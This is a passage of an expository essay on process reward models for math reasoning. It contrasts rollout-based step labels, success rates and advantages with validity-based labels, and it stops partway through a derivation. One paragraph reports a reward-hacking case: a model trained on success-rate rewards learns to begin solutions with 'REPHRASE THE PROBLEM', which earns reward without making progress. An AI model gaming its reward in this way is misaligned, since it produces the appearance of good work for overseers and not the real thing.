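# Does rollout success probability measure whether a reasoning step is valid, or only how useful it is to one policy?

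## How repeated completions turn a final answer into step labels

Language models solve mathematical problems by writing out a solution line by line and finishing with an answer. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of the solution, where a step is a marked-off unit such as a line or a paragraph. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem, and as rewards when they train the model that writes the solutions. A process reward model learns from steps that have already been labeled. One widely used method labels a step by having a language model finish the solution from that step many times. The label depends on how many of those attempts end in the right answer, so nobody has to judge the reasoning.

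### From human graders to automatic labels

A model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They asked human annotators to look for mistakes in solutions with correct final answers. In one model, trained by reinforcement learning only on whether its final answers were right, 12.4% of these solutions contained a wrong step. For a model trained on worked solutions and human judgements of each step, the figure was 3.8%. The two models' final-answer error rates were much closer, at 16.6% and 12.9%. The 12.4% is a rough estimate. It falls to 2.1% if an error counts only when both annotators saw it, and rises to 22.8% if one annotator is enough.

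Grading steps also helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a long solution caused a wrong answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a grader learns little from a label that only marks another attempt as wrong, and more from one that locates the first bad step. They also argued that step rewards are safer because they directly reinforce reasoning that people endorse, while answer rewards use the result as a proxy for it. Their process reward model, choosing among many sampled solutions, picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems in a held-out part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and clearly outperformed a model trained only on final answers.

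Both teams got their step labels from people. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues built a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their labellers, who had to pass a 30-question screening test, marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Neither team judged steps on correctness alone. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it was false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the solution, and Lightman and colleagues reserved "positive" for correct steps that also made progress.

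Labeling steps by hand was slow and expensive, and Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Rewarding Progress* that human step labels do not scale. By then an automatic method had been in circulation for months, and it had begun to look as good as human labeling, at least for choosing answers. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 solutions per problem from Google's Gemini Pro and used a process reward model to weight the vote among their answers. With a reward model trained on automatic labels, the vote was right on 69.4% of 500 MATH problems, against 67.2% for a plain majority vote. This reward model also did better than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

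### The labelling procedure

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) did much to spread the automatic method. It defines the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct final answer, regardless of whether the step follows from the lines above it. This definition lets a computer estimate a step's quality from the problem, its known answer and a language model.

A program first splits a model-written solution into steps, for instance at the line breaks. For each step, the program gives a language model, the *completer*, the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer writes the rest of the solution, through to a final answer. Each such continuation is a *rollout*. The completer is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next step a probability. It samples each next step from those probabilities, so two rollouts from the same point usually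 differ. After $N$ rollouts, the program compares each final answer with the known one and counts the matches, $K$.

There are two common ways to turn the count into a label. The *soft label* is the observed share of successes:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{K}{N}$$

The *hard label* is "correct" if at least one rollout succeeds ($K \geq 1$) and "incorrect" if none does ($K = 0$). Three right answers in eight rollouts give a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of "correct", and the hard label would be the same with one right answer or eight. No person or model checks whether the step itself is right at any point in this procedure.

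The number of rollouts per step is usually small because each one requires generating a whole solution's worth of text. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) use eight per step in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used eight in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, and afterwards described estimates from eight completions as crude and highly variable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train on a dataset with sixteen per step in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*.

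Labellers can also save rollouts by checking fewer steps. A common convention counts every step after the first error as incorrect, so labellers only need to find the first error in a failed solution. Luo and colleagues find it by binary search. They sample rollouts from the middle of the solution; if none succeeds, they look for the error in the first half, and otherwise in the second. For a sixteen-step solution, this takes four checks instead of sixteen, or 32 rollouts instead of 128 at eight rollouts per check. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, adjust the starting point of the search and the number of rollouts to the difficulty of the problem, and report using 64% less computation than checking the steps in order. Binary search works only if a successful rollout from the midpoint means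 that the first half contains no error, so it already assumes that the hard label shows whether a step is valid.

Labeling steps by repeated completions requires a final answer to compare with. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the labels as "anchored to the final target". A mathematical proof has no such target, because the question already states what is to be proved, so work on proofs uses other methods. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to read proofs and find their faults. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) has a model write each step in both English and the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and labels the English step using Lean's check of the formal version. Rollouts are still commonly used for problems with a short, checkable answer.

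### Success rate and advantage

Let $s$ be the problem and the steps written so far, and let $a$ be the next step. The soft label estimates the *success rate* $Q(s,a)$, which is the probability that the completer reaches the right final answer after $a$, and it converges to this value as the number of rollouts grows. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, where $Q$ is the expected reward after an action. Setlur and colleagues use it to describe what process reward models like *Math-Shepherd* learn to predict.

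There is also a success rate before the step, $V(s)$. At that point the completer has not yet chosen how to go on, so $V$ is an average of $Q$ over all the steps it might write next, each weighted by the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the completer gives it:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

The *advantage* of a step is the difference that it makes to the success rate:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

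Estimating $V$ requires no new method, because the partial solution before one step is the same as the partial solution after the previous step. The $V$ of each step is therefore the $Q$ of the step before it, so rollouts from every point in a solution also give all the advantages.

A small problem shows how these quantities behave. How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is $33 + 20 - 6 = 47$. We can also count the integers divisible by neither and subtract. There are 8 of these in every 15 consecutive integers, which gives 48 from 1 to 90. Another 5 fall between 91 and 100, for a total of 53, and $100 - 53 = 47$.

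Now suppose that a completer opens in one of these two ways. The numbers here are invented. Two times in three it starts by counting the multiples of 3, and from there it reaches 47 with probability 0.70. One time in three it starts by counting the integers divisible by neither, and from there it reaches 47 with probability only 0.40, perhaps because it tends to fumble the last incomplete block or forgets to subtract from 100. The success rate at the start is then

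$$V = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.70) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.40) = 0.60$$

| Opening | Chosen | $Q$ | $A = Q - V$ | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the multiples of 3 | 2 times in 3 | 0.70 | +0.10 | Yes |
| Count the integers divisible by neither | 1 time in 3 | 0.40 | −0.20 | Yes |

Both openings are *valid*, in the sense that each follows from the problem and the steps before it, regardless of who continues the solution. Yet one has a positive advantage and the other a negative one. Because $V$ is a weighted average of the $Q$ values, the advantages, weighted in the same way, must add up to zero. So whenever every option is valid and the completer succeeds more often after some than after others, at least one valid step must have a negative advantage.

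### What eight rollouts can tell apart

With only eight rollouts, chance can also make the label wrong. If the rollouts are independent and the true success rate is $Q$, all eight fail with probability $(1-Q)^8$. A valid step that this completer rarely continues to the right answer might have a success rate of 0.1. All eight of its rollouts would then fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, giving it the hard label "incorrect". An invalid step, such as the claim that there are 34 multiples of 3 up to 100, might have a success rate of 0.2 because the completer sometimes recounts and corrects the error. It would get the hard label "correct" with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%.

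With sixteen rollouts, the first figure falls to 19%, but the second rises to 97%, because the extra rollouts give both the valid and the invalid step more chances to produce one success. As $N$ grows, the hard label becomes a test of whether the completer can *ever* reach the right answer from a given step.

Hard labels also hide the difference between the two openings of the counting problem. With eight rollouts each, the first would be labeled correct practically always and the second 98% of the time. Soft labels reflect the difference, but unreliably. At these success rates, the standard deviation of a soft label from eight rollouts is between 0.16 and 0.17, and about one time in six the second opening would score at least as high as the first. Advantages are even noisier, because each is the difference between two noisy estimates. For the first opening, the standard deviation of that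 difference is about 0.24, more than twice the true advantage of 0.10.

A process reward model trained in the usual way minimizes its loss by predicting the average label for steps of a given kind. If it fits soft labels perfectly, its score for a step is therefore $Q$. If it fits hard labels from eight rollouts perfectly, the score is $1 - (1-Q)^8$, which is already 0.57 when $Q$ is 0.1 and above 0.99 when $Q$ is 0.5. Training on a large dataset can average out noise in individual labels, but it doesn't change this relationship between $Q$ and the score.

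Li and colleagues separate the true success probability, which is hidden, from the count of $K$ successes in $N$ rollouts, which is evidence about it. Even if we knew that the two openings had success probabilities of exactly 0.70 and 0.40, it would still be unclear what the gap of 0.30 measures. Xie and colleagues hold that a step's correctness belongs to the reasoning itself and cannot vary with the policy that continues it. On that view the gap is a defect in the label, because both openings are valid. Setlur and colleagues think a step's reward should measure progress towards the right answer under some well-chosen policy. The gap is then what the label should record, though a completer with better arithmetic might shrink or reverse it. The advantage can also be read causally, as showing that counting the integers divisible by neither lowered the chance of success by 0.20 and so contributed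 to the failures that followed. But that opening still leads to the correct answer, 47, in 40% of rollouts, and in those solutions it is part of how the completer got there.

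## The view that a step label should report validity

The main argument for labeling validity is that a step either follows from the problem and the steps before it or doesn't, regardless of who writes the rest of the solution. Counting the integers from 1 to 100 divisible by neither 3 nor 5 and subtracting from 100 gives 47, whichever language model continues from there. If a completer with better arithmetic took over from the same opening and succeeded 95% of the time instead of 40%, the soft label would more than double even though the step was unchanged. Mathematicians judge proofs by validity too, and a referee who finds a gap on page 3 counts it as a gap even if the author would have recovered by page 10.

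In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues distinguish process reward models from value models. A process reward model judges whether the current step is correct, and that judgement should be deterministic. A value model predicts how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. Rollouts estimate this likelihood, so by these definitions a model trained on rollout labels is a value model. They object to soft labels in particular because many completely correct steps get labels below 1, which makes it harder for the model to tell good steps from bad ones. Xie and colleagues, who hold that correctness is intrinsic to the reasoning, treat the mismatch between correctness and rollout labels as noise. A false positive is a wrong step that the completer goes on to correct, and a false negative is a right step after which the completer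 makes a mistake.

The original reason for grading steps also supports this view. Step grading was meant to avoid using the result as a proxy for the reasoning, but a label computed from final answers uses that same proxy for each step.

Validity labels can also be multiplied to check a whole solution. If 1 marks a valid step and 0 an invalid one, the product is 1 exactly when every step is valid. Multiplying success rates can give different results for solutions that both end in the right answer. For example, rates of 0.7 and 1 give 0.70, while rates of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 0.50. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* when they combined step scores to choose among answers. Multiplying scores from a grader trained on rollout labels worked poorly in every setting they tried. With a grader trained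 on human labels, multiplication worked about as well as the best alternative, taking the lowest score.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some authors define process reward models as value functions, whereas they use the term for models that judge whether steps are correct. *Math-Shepherd* defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so a soft label of 0.40 is not a mistake unless someone reads it as a 60% chance that the step is wrong. The hard label is harder to defend because its two values are called "correct" and "incorrect".

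### Definitions of a valid step

Feng and colleagues pointed out that earlier work on step labels had relied on the idea of a correct step without formally defining it. They proposed two axioms:

1. If every step of a solution is correct, its final answer is correct.
2. If any step of a solution is incorrect, its final answer is incorrect.

They derive from these axioms that a step is correct if and only if at least one solution with a right answer contains it and the steps before it. With unlimited rollouts, the hard label would mark exactly these steps as correct. The "if" direction holds because, by the second axiom, a solution with a right answer has no incorrect steps. The "only if" direction needs an assumption that the axioms do not supply, that every correct partial solution has some correct ending. This seems harmless, since a solver can always start the problem again.

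The second axiom is the weak point. When a completer corrects the false claim that there are 34 multiples of 3 and reaches the right answer, 47, the definition counts the false claim as correct because the solution's answer is right. Taken literally, the definition would count nearly every step as correct, since a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any continuation, including one that begins by retracting the last line. Wrong steps are also not rare in solutions with right answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that annotators who checked right-answer solutions from a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model by hand found flawed reasoning in 5.1% of those for GSM8K (grade-school problems), 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH (the last two are sets of olympiad-level problems).

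A definition can avoid this by leaving out the final answer. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) define a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They then label each *prefix*, meaning the problem and all the steps so far, by whether it contains an error. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, so a single erroneous step makes the whole solution count as erroneous.

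They still rely on the final answer when they train a grader, though. Their method needs no rollouts or step labels, only a mark for each whole solution based on whether its answer is right. They acknowledge that some solutions with right answers are flawed, which breaks the assumption that a right answer means an error-free solution. To measure the effect, they replaced up to 20% of the error-free solutions in a training set with flawed ones still marked correct. They scored the graders on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a grader must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on flawed and on error-free solutions. With 20% replaced, F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, but the hand checks found a rate of flawed solutions above 20% on both sets of olympiad-level problems.

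Logic puzzles allow a stricter test, because a program can decide what follows from the clues. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write each deduction both in ordinary language and as a formula. They pass the formula to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true together. One of their examples has three houses in a row, each with one person, one pet and one drink. Three of the clues are that Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat owner, that Bob's house serves tea, and that House 2 serves tea.

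| Kind of step | What the solver must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The step is consistent with the rules and clues, and its negation is not | Alice does not live in House 3 |
| Tautological | The step follows from the rules alone, without the clues | No two houses have the same pet |
| Novel | The step is valid, is neither tautological nor a restated clue, and does not follow from the rules and the earlier accepted steps | Bob owns the cat |
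| Contradictory | The step is inconsistent with the rules, the clues and the earlier accepted steps taken together | Bob drinks coffee |

These verdicts meet the demand that a label not depend on the policy, because Z3 gives the same result whoever wrote the step and whoever continues from it. Z3 also doesn't check how the writer reached the step. The zebra puzzles in the experiments have exactly one solution, so each statement about who lives where either follows from the clues or contradicts them. A correct guess therefore counts as valid, and so does the full correct answer written as the first line. "Valid" here means that the step follows from the clues, even if the solution gives no argument for it.

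### After the first error

Jia and colleagues show a solution to a problem about seating six German, five French and three Italian delegates in a row, with each country's delegates together. The first two steps correctly find that there are 6 ways to order the countries, and 720, 120 and 6 ways to arrange the German, French and Italian delegates. The third step multiplies these numbers but gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400, and the fourth step gives this incorrect product as the answer.

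It is unclear whether the fourth step should count as wrong, because it is false but follows from the line above it. A solution can also make a true statement after an error without relying on it. After wrongly claiming that there are 34 multiples of 3 up to 100, it might correctly state that there are 20 multiples of 5, which does not depend on the error. Textbook logic doesn't help, because a false arithmetical claim contradicts the facts of arithmetic, and everything follows from a contradiction, so every later line would count as valid.

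Researchers follow different conventions for labeling the steps after a first error. Zhang and colleagues remove every step after the first one labeled "incorrect" from their training data, because they think the validity of those steps no longer matters. Feng and colleagues count all the later steps as incorrect, but note that Lightman and colleagues' human labels could mark a later step correct, since a step need not depend on everything before it. Gadetsky and colleagues train only on the position of the first error. Jia and colleagues label prefixes, which avoids this question, but their labels no longer describe individual steps. Rollouts also start from a whole prefix, so a true and relevant step can get a low score because of an earlier mistake.

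Ali and colleagues avoid this problem more cleanly. Their solver checks each step's validity against the original rules and clues, and it never adds contradictory steps to the list of accepted ones. An early mistake therefore cannot affect the label of a later step. By the same principle, the fourth step of the seating solution would be invalid, and "there are 20 multiples of 5" would be valid.

Self-correction is a further problem for prefix labels, because a solution stays marked as flawed even after the model notices a false line and retracts it. Jia and colleagues suggest representing the reasoning as a graph of claims, deleting those the model has retracted, and judging only what remains. A correction would then lower the estimated chance of error. They describe this as a possible extension and have not tested it.

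### Valid steps that nobody needs

A solution can consist entirely of valid steps and make no progress toward the answer, for instance by repeating that there are 33 multiples of 3. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) tested how graders treat such steps. They inserted more than 20,000 true but unnecessary steps into 7,473 worked solutions from GSM8K. Some repeated or paraphrased an earlier step, some split one into needless fragments, and others argued in a circle or stated something irrelevant. They checked 120 of the machine-written insertions by hand and found few failures, mostly among the fragments.

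Most graders accepted the useless steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of Zhang and colleagues' process reward models, accepted 83.7% of the plain duplicates and 89.6% of the irrelevant steps. ReasonEval-34B, which has a separate score for redundancy, accepted 77.8% of the duplicates but only 3.3% of the irrelevant steps.

Lee and Yu call accepting duplicated steps a blind spot. If a step label is supposed to indicate validity, accepting them is correct, because repeating a true statement does not make it false. By that standard, the 72-billion-parameter model erred by rejecting 16% of the duplicates, when it rejected only about 5% of the original steps.

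Necessity is also a different kind of property. Lee and Yu note that human judgements of it are often subjective, and their own test of it relies on a policy. They shortened solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, removed the final answer, and had the model work it out again from what was left. Merging and trimming the steps that their measure flagged cut the length of GSM8K solutions by 31% and lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 81.1%. When they instead deleted steps that made little progress, accuracy dropped by 5.4 points. So some steps that added almost no information still helped this model reach an answer, though another reader might not have needed them.

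Ali and colleagues use "novel" steps to try to define progress without reference to a reader, but their definition is narrow. A step can be novel only if it draws something further from the clues. Once a solution has established that Bob lives in House 2 and that Alice does not live in House 3, the rules imply that Alice lives in House 1. Most people would call that step progress, but it is not novel. By analogy, $33 + 20 - 6 = 47$ would not count as novel in the counting problem, because it only combines earlier results.

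Rewarding novelty worked well. Ali and colleagues trained four models by reinforcement learning on three kinds of logic problem, and their solver-based reward beat rewards for the final answer alone in every case. One model with four billion parameters reached 73.7% accuracy on zebra puzzles, against 67.3% with the better of two answer-only rewards. Without the novelty term, its accuracy fell to 61.4%. The remaining reward still penalized contradictions, which are the only invalid steps possible in a puzzle with one solution, but it did not reward valid deductions. In the puzzles this version solved, 98% of the formulas the solver could read were valid, but the solutions averaged 35 steps instead of 22. Removing the novelty term did the clearest harm on zebra puzzles, but on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, all four models still did better without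 it than with answer-only rewards.

### When rollouts would report validity

None of this means that rollouts can't measure validity. They would do so exactly if the completer met two conditions:

1. From a sound prefix, it always reaches the right answer.
2. After an error, it never does.

The success rate would then be 1 for a sound prefix and 0 for any other, so a single rollout would settle the label. With unlimited rollouts, the hard label would only require the completer to have some chance of success from every sound prefix, but the completer would still have to fail every time from an unsound one. Skill makes success from sound prefixes more likely, but it can also lead to success from unsound ones, since a completer that notices mistakes will sometimes repair them. Even a completer that never repaired anything could succeed from an unsound prefix if two errors cancelled out.

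Real completers fall well short of this. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found that they agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. They then tried to enforce the second condition by having a judge model read each successful rollout and counting it as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step in question. This raised agreement for every completer, but never above 71%. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because the human labels also took progress into account.

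When the conditions fail, rollouts can still be evidence of validity, and Bayes' rule gives their weight. Suppose that the completer succeeds with probability $q_v$ after a valid step and $q_i$ after an invalid one. After $K$ successes in $N$ independent rollouts,

$$\frac{P(\text{valid} \mid K)}{P(\text{invalid} \mid K)} = \frac{P(\text{valid})}{P(\text{invalid})} \times \left(\frac{q_v}{q_i}\right)^{K} \left(\frac{1-q_v}{1-q_i}\right)^{N-K}$$

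Take a hard problem, with invented rates of $q_v = 0.10$ and $q_i = 0.05$, and a step that we think is valid with probability 0.8 before seeing any rollouts. Now all eight rollouts fail. A valid step has this result with probability $0.9^8 = 0.430$ and an invalid one with probability $0.95^8 = 0.663$, so the chance that the step is valid is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.430}{0.8 \times 0.430 + 0.2 \times 0.663} = 0.72$$

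The hard label is "incorrect", but the step is probably still valid. Only after 26 failures in a row would the chance that it is valid fall below one half. On an easier problem, where rollouts succeed at a rate of 0.7 from a valid step and 0.2 from an invalid one, the same eight failures leave about a 1 in 640 chance that the step is valid.

| Successes in 8 | Chance that the step is valid, rates 0.10 and 0.05 | Chance that the step is valid, rates 0.7 and 0.2 |
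|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 85% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 96% | 56% |

A step with one success in eight rollouts gets the hard label "correct" on both problems. That label is reasonable on the hard problem, but on the easier one the step is almost certainly invalid. If 80% of steps are valid, and rollouts succeed with probability 0.10 from valid steps and 0.05 from invalid ones, the hard label would be right for only 59% of steps. Calling every step valid would be right for 80%, without any rollouts.

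Later failures are evidence about an earlier step's validity whenever valid and invalid steps succeed at different rates, and the strength of that evidence depends on how far apart the rates are. Xie and colleagues' claim that later failures provide no observable evidence that an earlier step was wrong is therefore too strong. Failures can even be evidence that the step is valid. If valid steps on some problem succeed at a rate of 0.1 and invalid ones at 0.2, eight failures raise the chance that the step is valid from 80% to 91%.

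The calculation also makes rollouts look better than they are, because it treats $q_v$ and $q_i$ as known and the same for every step. In practice they vary with the problem, the step and the completer, and estimating them requires another way to check which steps are valid.

### Checking the step itself

Human labels are the usual standard for whether a step is valid. Graders trained on them are better at finding the first error in a solution than graders trained on a model's judgements or on rollouts. But human labels also contain errors, and Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which solutions contained a mistake. Annotators also have to decide how much reasoning a step may skip, and how to label a line such as "let's try counting the multiples of 3", which can't be false because it makes no claim.

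A model judge reads a step and assesses its validity directly. Its typical fault is missing errors. In the ProcessBench results that Xie and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct correctly passed more than 90% of error-free solutions on all four problem sets, but it located the first error in 63% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 37% of those to Omni-MATH problems. GPT-4o found somewhat more of the errors but also raised more false alarms, passing 58% of the error-free solutions on OlympiadBench. Both models date from 2024, and their average F1 scores were about 62 and 61. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model from the same year, scored 87.9, so the weakness of those two models is not inherent to model judges.

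Judges can also fail when they assess several solutions together. Gadetsky and colleagues had a model do this, and took its verdict on each step from the probability it gave to a plus or minus sign after that step. A grader trained on these joint assessments was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first errors than the same base model judging solutions one at a time. But the joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution in the batch had the same verdict, regardless of where the errors were, and the researchers had to correct for this.

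For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues ran a judge and rollouts on the same 860,000 solutions. The two methods agreed about where the error was in only about 40% of the solutions, so at least one method was wrong about each of the other 60%. Both methods can be wrong even when they agree, but Zhang and colleagues got a much better grader by discarding the solutions on which the methods disagreed.

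A solver doesn't make this kind of mistake about the formulas it receives, but the translation into formulas can be wrong. In the system of Ali and colleagues, the model that solves the puzzle also translates the clues, and Z3 checks the steps against that translation. The solver may reject sound deductions if the model turns "immediately to the left of" into "somewhere to the left of", and may approve false ones if the model swaps left and right. The system checks that the translated clues have a single solution, but a mistranslated puzzle can have one too. The solver still found the output consistent for 84 of the 184 zebra puzzles that the four-billion-parameter model got wrong. The system also doesn't check the ordinary-language half of each step, so a correct formula can appear with an explanation that does not support it.

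## The view that a step label should report usefulness to a policy

If a step label is meant to help a model reach more right answers, it may not matter whether the label measures validity. Setlur and colleagues start from this position. They want step rewards to raise final accuracy through search or training, and they judge a reward by how well it does that. A model may have to write trivial or repetitive steps on its way to a solution, and they allow that it may need incorrect ones too. A reward for validity would penalize a wrong guess that leads the model to the right method and give full credit to a true step that leads nowhere.

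Setlur and colleagues also noted that, by 2024, process reward models trained on automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over reward models that judge the final answer alone. They thought earlier work had rewarded the wrong quantity, $Q$ instead of $A$, and had measured it with the wrong completer.

### Progress instead of success rate

$Q$ and $A$ are interchangeable for choosing the next step of a single partial solution. The success rate before the step, $V(s)$, is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. But $Q$ and $A$ can rank steps differently when the steps come from different partial solutions. Beam search compares such steps because it samples several next steps for each partial solution, scores all the results together and keeps a fixed number of the best.

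In Setlur and colleagues' example, the beam holds two partial solutions with three candidate steps each. Ranking by $Q$ keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20, because the first step follows a partial solution that was already more likely to succeed. With invented rates, the first step might lower the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and the second might raise it from 0.20 to 0.40.

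Keeping the first step is not obviously a mistake, since 0.55 is still the better bet if the completer has to finish from there. The argument for $A$ is about exploration. A search that always follows the highest $Q$ can fill its beam with continuations of one promising start, and then has nothing to fall back on if that start fails. So Setlur and colleagues keep $Q$ and add the advantage to it. They score a step by

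$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that writes the solution, $\mu$ is the completer used to measure progress, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. They call a model trained to predict $A^{\mu}$ a *process advantage verifier*.

When $Q^{\mu}$ replaced $A^{\mu}$ in training, the model learned to begin its solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable completer succeeds about as often after this line as before it, so the line had a high $Q^{\mu}$ without helping. One such solution gave 104,005 as the number of four-person committees that a club of 25 can form, when the answer is 12,650. Rewarding $A^{\mu}$ removes the incentive to write the line because its advantage is close to zero, whereas a fixed reward for each valid step would leave that incentive in place.

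### Choosing the completer

The obvious completer is the policy in training, but its advantages add nothing to the outcome reward. Policy-gradient training raises or lowers the probability of each step according to its score. If $\mu = \pi$, the score is

$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\pi} = (1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi} - \alpha V^{\pi}$$

The last term is the same for every step the policy might take from $s$, so it cancels out of the average update. This leaves the update from the outcome reward alone, multiplied by $1+\alpha$, and developers can already change the size of an update by adjusting the learning rate.

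A different completer can add information, but not if it is so weak that it fails after any step or so strong that it succeeds after any step, because the advantages are then near zero. Setlur and colleagues recommend a *best-of-K* completer, which samples $K$ completions and succeeds if any of them is right. If a single completion succeeds with probability $Q$, the best-of-K completer succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$, which is also the probability that a hard label from $K$ rollouts is positive. A hard label from eight rollouts therefore measures how useful a step is to a much stronger solver than the one that generated the rollouts.

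The right $K$ depends on how hard the problem is. The table shows the gap in success rate between the two openings of the counting problem, and then between two steps on a hard problem.

| $K$ | Gap when $Q$ is 0.70 and 0.40 | Gap when $Q$ is 0.10 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 16 | below 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 128 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

Extra attempts only shrink the difference on the easier problem, but on the hard one they widen it at first and then eliminate it there too.

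The completer must also broadly agree with the policy about which steps are good, or it will reward openings that the policy cannot finish. Setlur and colleagues offer a theorem that combines the two requirements. It says that one update improves the policy more when $A^{\mu}$ varies more across the policy's steps, and less when $A^{\mu}$ and $A^{\pi}$ conflict. The proof in their appendix loses a minus sign, however. With $\alpha = 1$ and a small learning rate $\eta$, the update multiplies the probability of each step by about $1 + \eta(A^{\pi} + A^{\mu})$, before normalization. Averaging $A^{\pi}$ under the new probabilities gives the improvement:

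$$\text{gain} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[(A^{\pi})^2 + A^{\pi}A^{\mu}\right]$$

The completer appears only in the second term, so variation in $A^{\mu}$ helps immediately only where it agrees with $A^{\pi}$. If the policy fails whatever it does next, $A^{\pi}$ is zero and there is no immediate gain. The completer can still steer the policy towards better partial solutions, which the policy may learn to finish in later updates. This delayed benefit fits Setlur and colleagues' emphasis on exploration, but their theorem does not establish it.

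A toy experiment shows that the completer's strength matters. The experiment trained a small network to write sequences containing a hidden run of five numbers, with a reward only for the complete run. The completer had an adjustable preference for the correct next number. When that preference was set to 10, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Only completers with a preference between 8 and 15 helped.

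### Results in search and training

For the search experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. They trained verifiers on more than 300,000 partial solutions, with 20 rollouts from each, and derived the best-of-4 success rates from the formula above. Beam search with $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$ was 8 to 10% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model. They report that it was 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient in their abstract and 5 to 10 times in their results section. Beam search with $Q^{\pi}$ alone is a fairer baseline because only the score differs, and they report that their method was 8 times more compute-efficient than that.

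The choice of completer had the expected effect. For the 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 did better than both best-of-2 and best-of-32. When the three models served as completers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model benefited more from the 9-billion-parameter model than from itself.

In reinforcement learning, adding the advantages improved the smaller model by 11% and the 9-billion-parameter model by 15% over their starting points. Both gains were more than 7% larger than those from outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to match the outcome-only result. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best completer for both, even though the policies in training soon overtook it, so a useful completer doesn't have to solve problems better than the policy it helps.

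Training with advantages also kept the solutions more varied. The chance that at least one of $N$ sampled solutions was right was more than 7% higher than after outcome-only training, for every $N$ up to 128. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-only model did worse than the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning.

These experiments used one family of models and one set of competition problems, and later work is hard to compare with them directly because it adapted the method. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) re-implements it with a best-of-4 completer, but estimates success rates by direct rollouts instead of a trained verifier, and subtracts the average reward of a group of solutions from the outcome reward. Best-of-K does not help when a model never solves a problem, because $1-(1-0)^4$ is still zero, and so is every advantage. *Optimizing Test-Time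 Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures progress across successive attempts within one long piece of reasoning, instead of across the steps of one attempt. Its completer can be a model that guesses the best answer from the attempts so far.

### Why the advantages add up to the outcome

Take a solution with steps $a_1, \dots, a_H$, and let $s_h$ be the problem and the steps before $a_h$. The success rate after one step is the success rate before the next, so $Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = V^{\mu}(s_{h+1})$. After the last step nothing remains to complete, and the success rate is simply the outcome $R$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When we add up the advantages, every intermediate success rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

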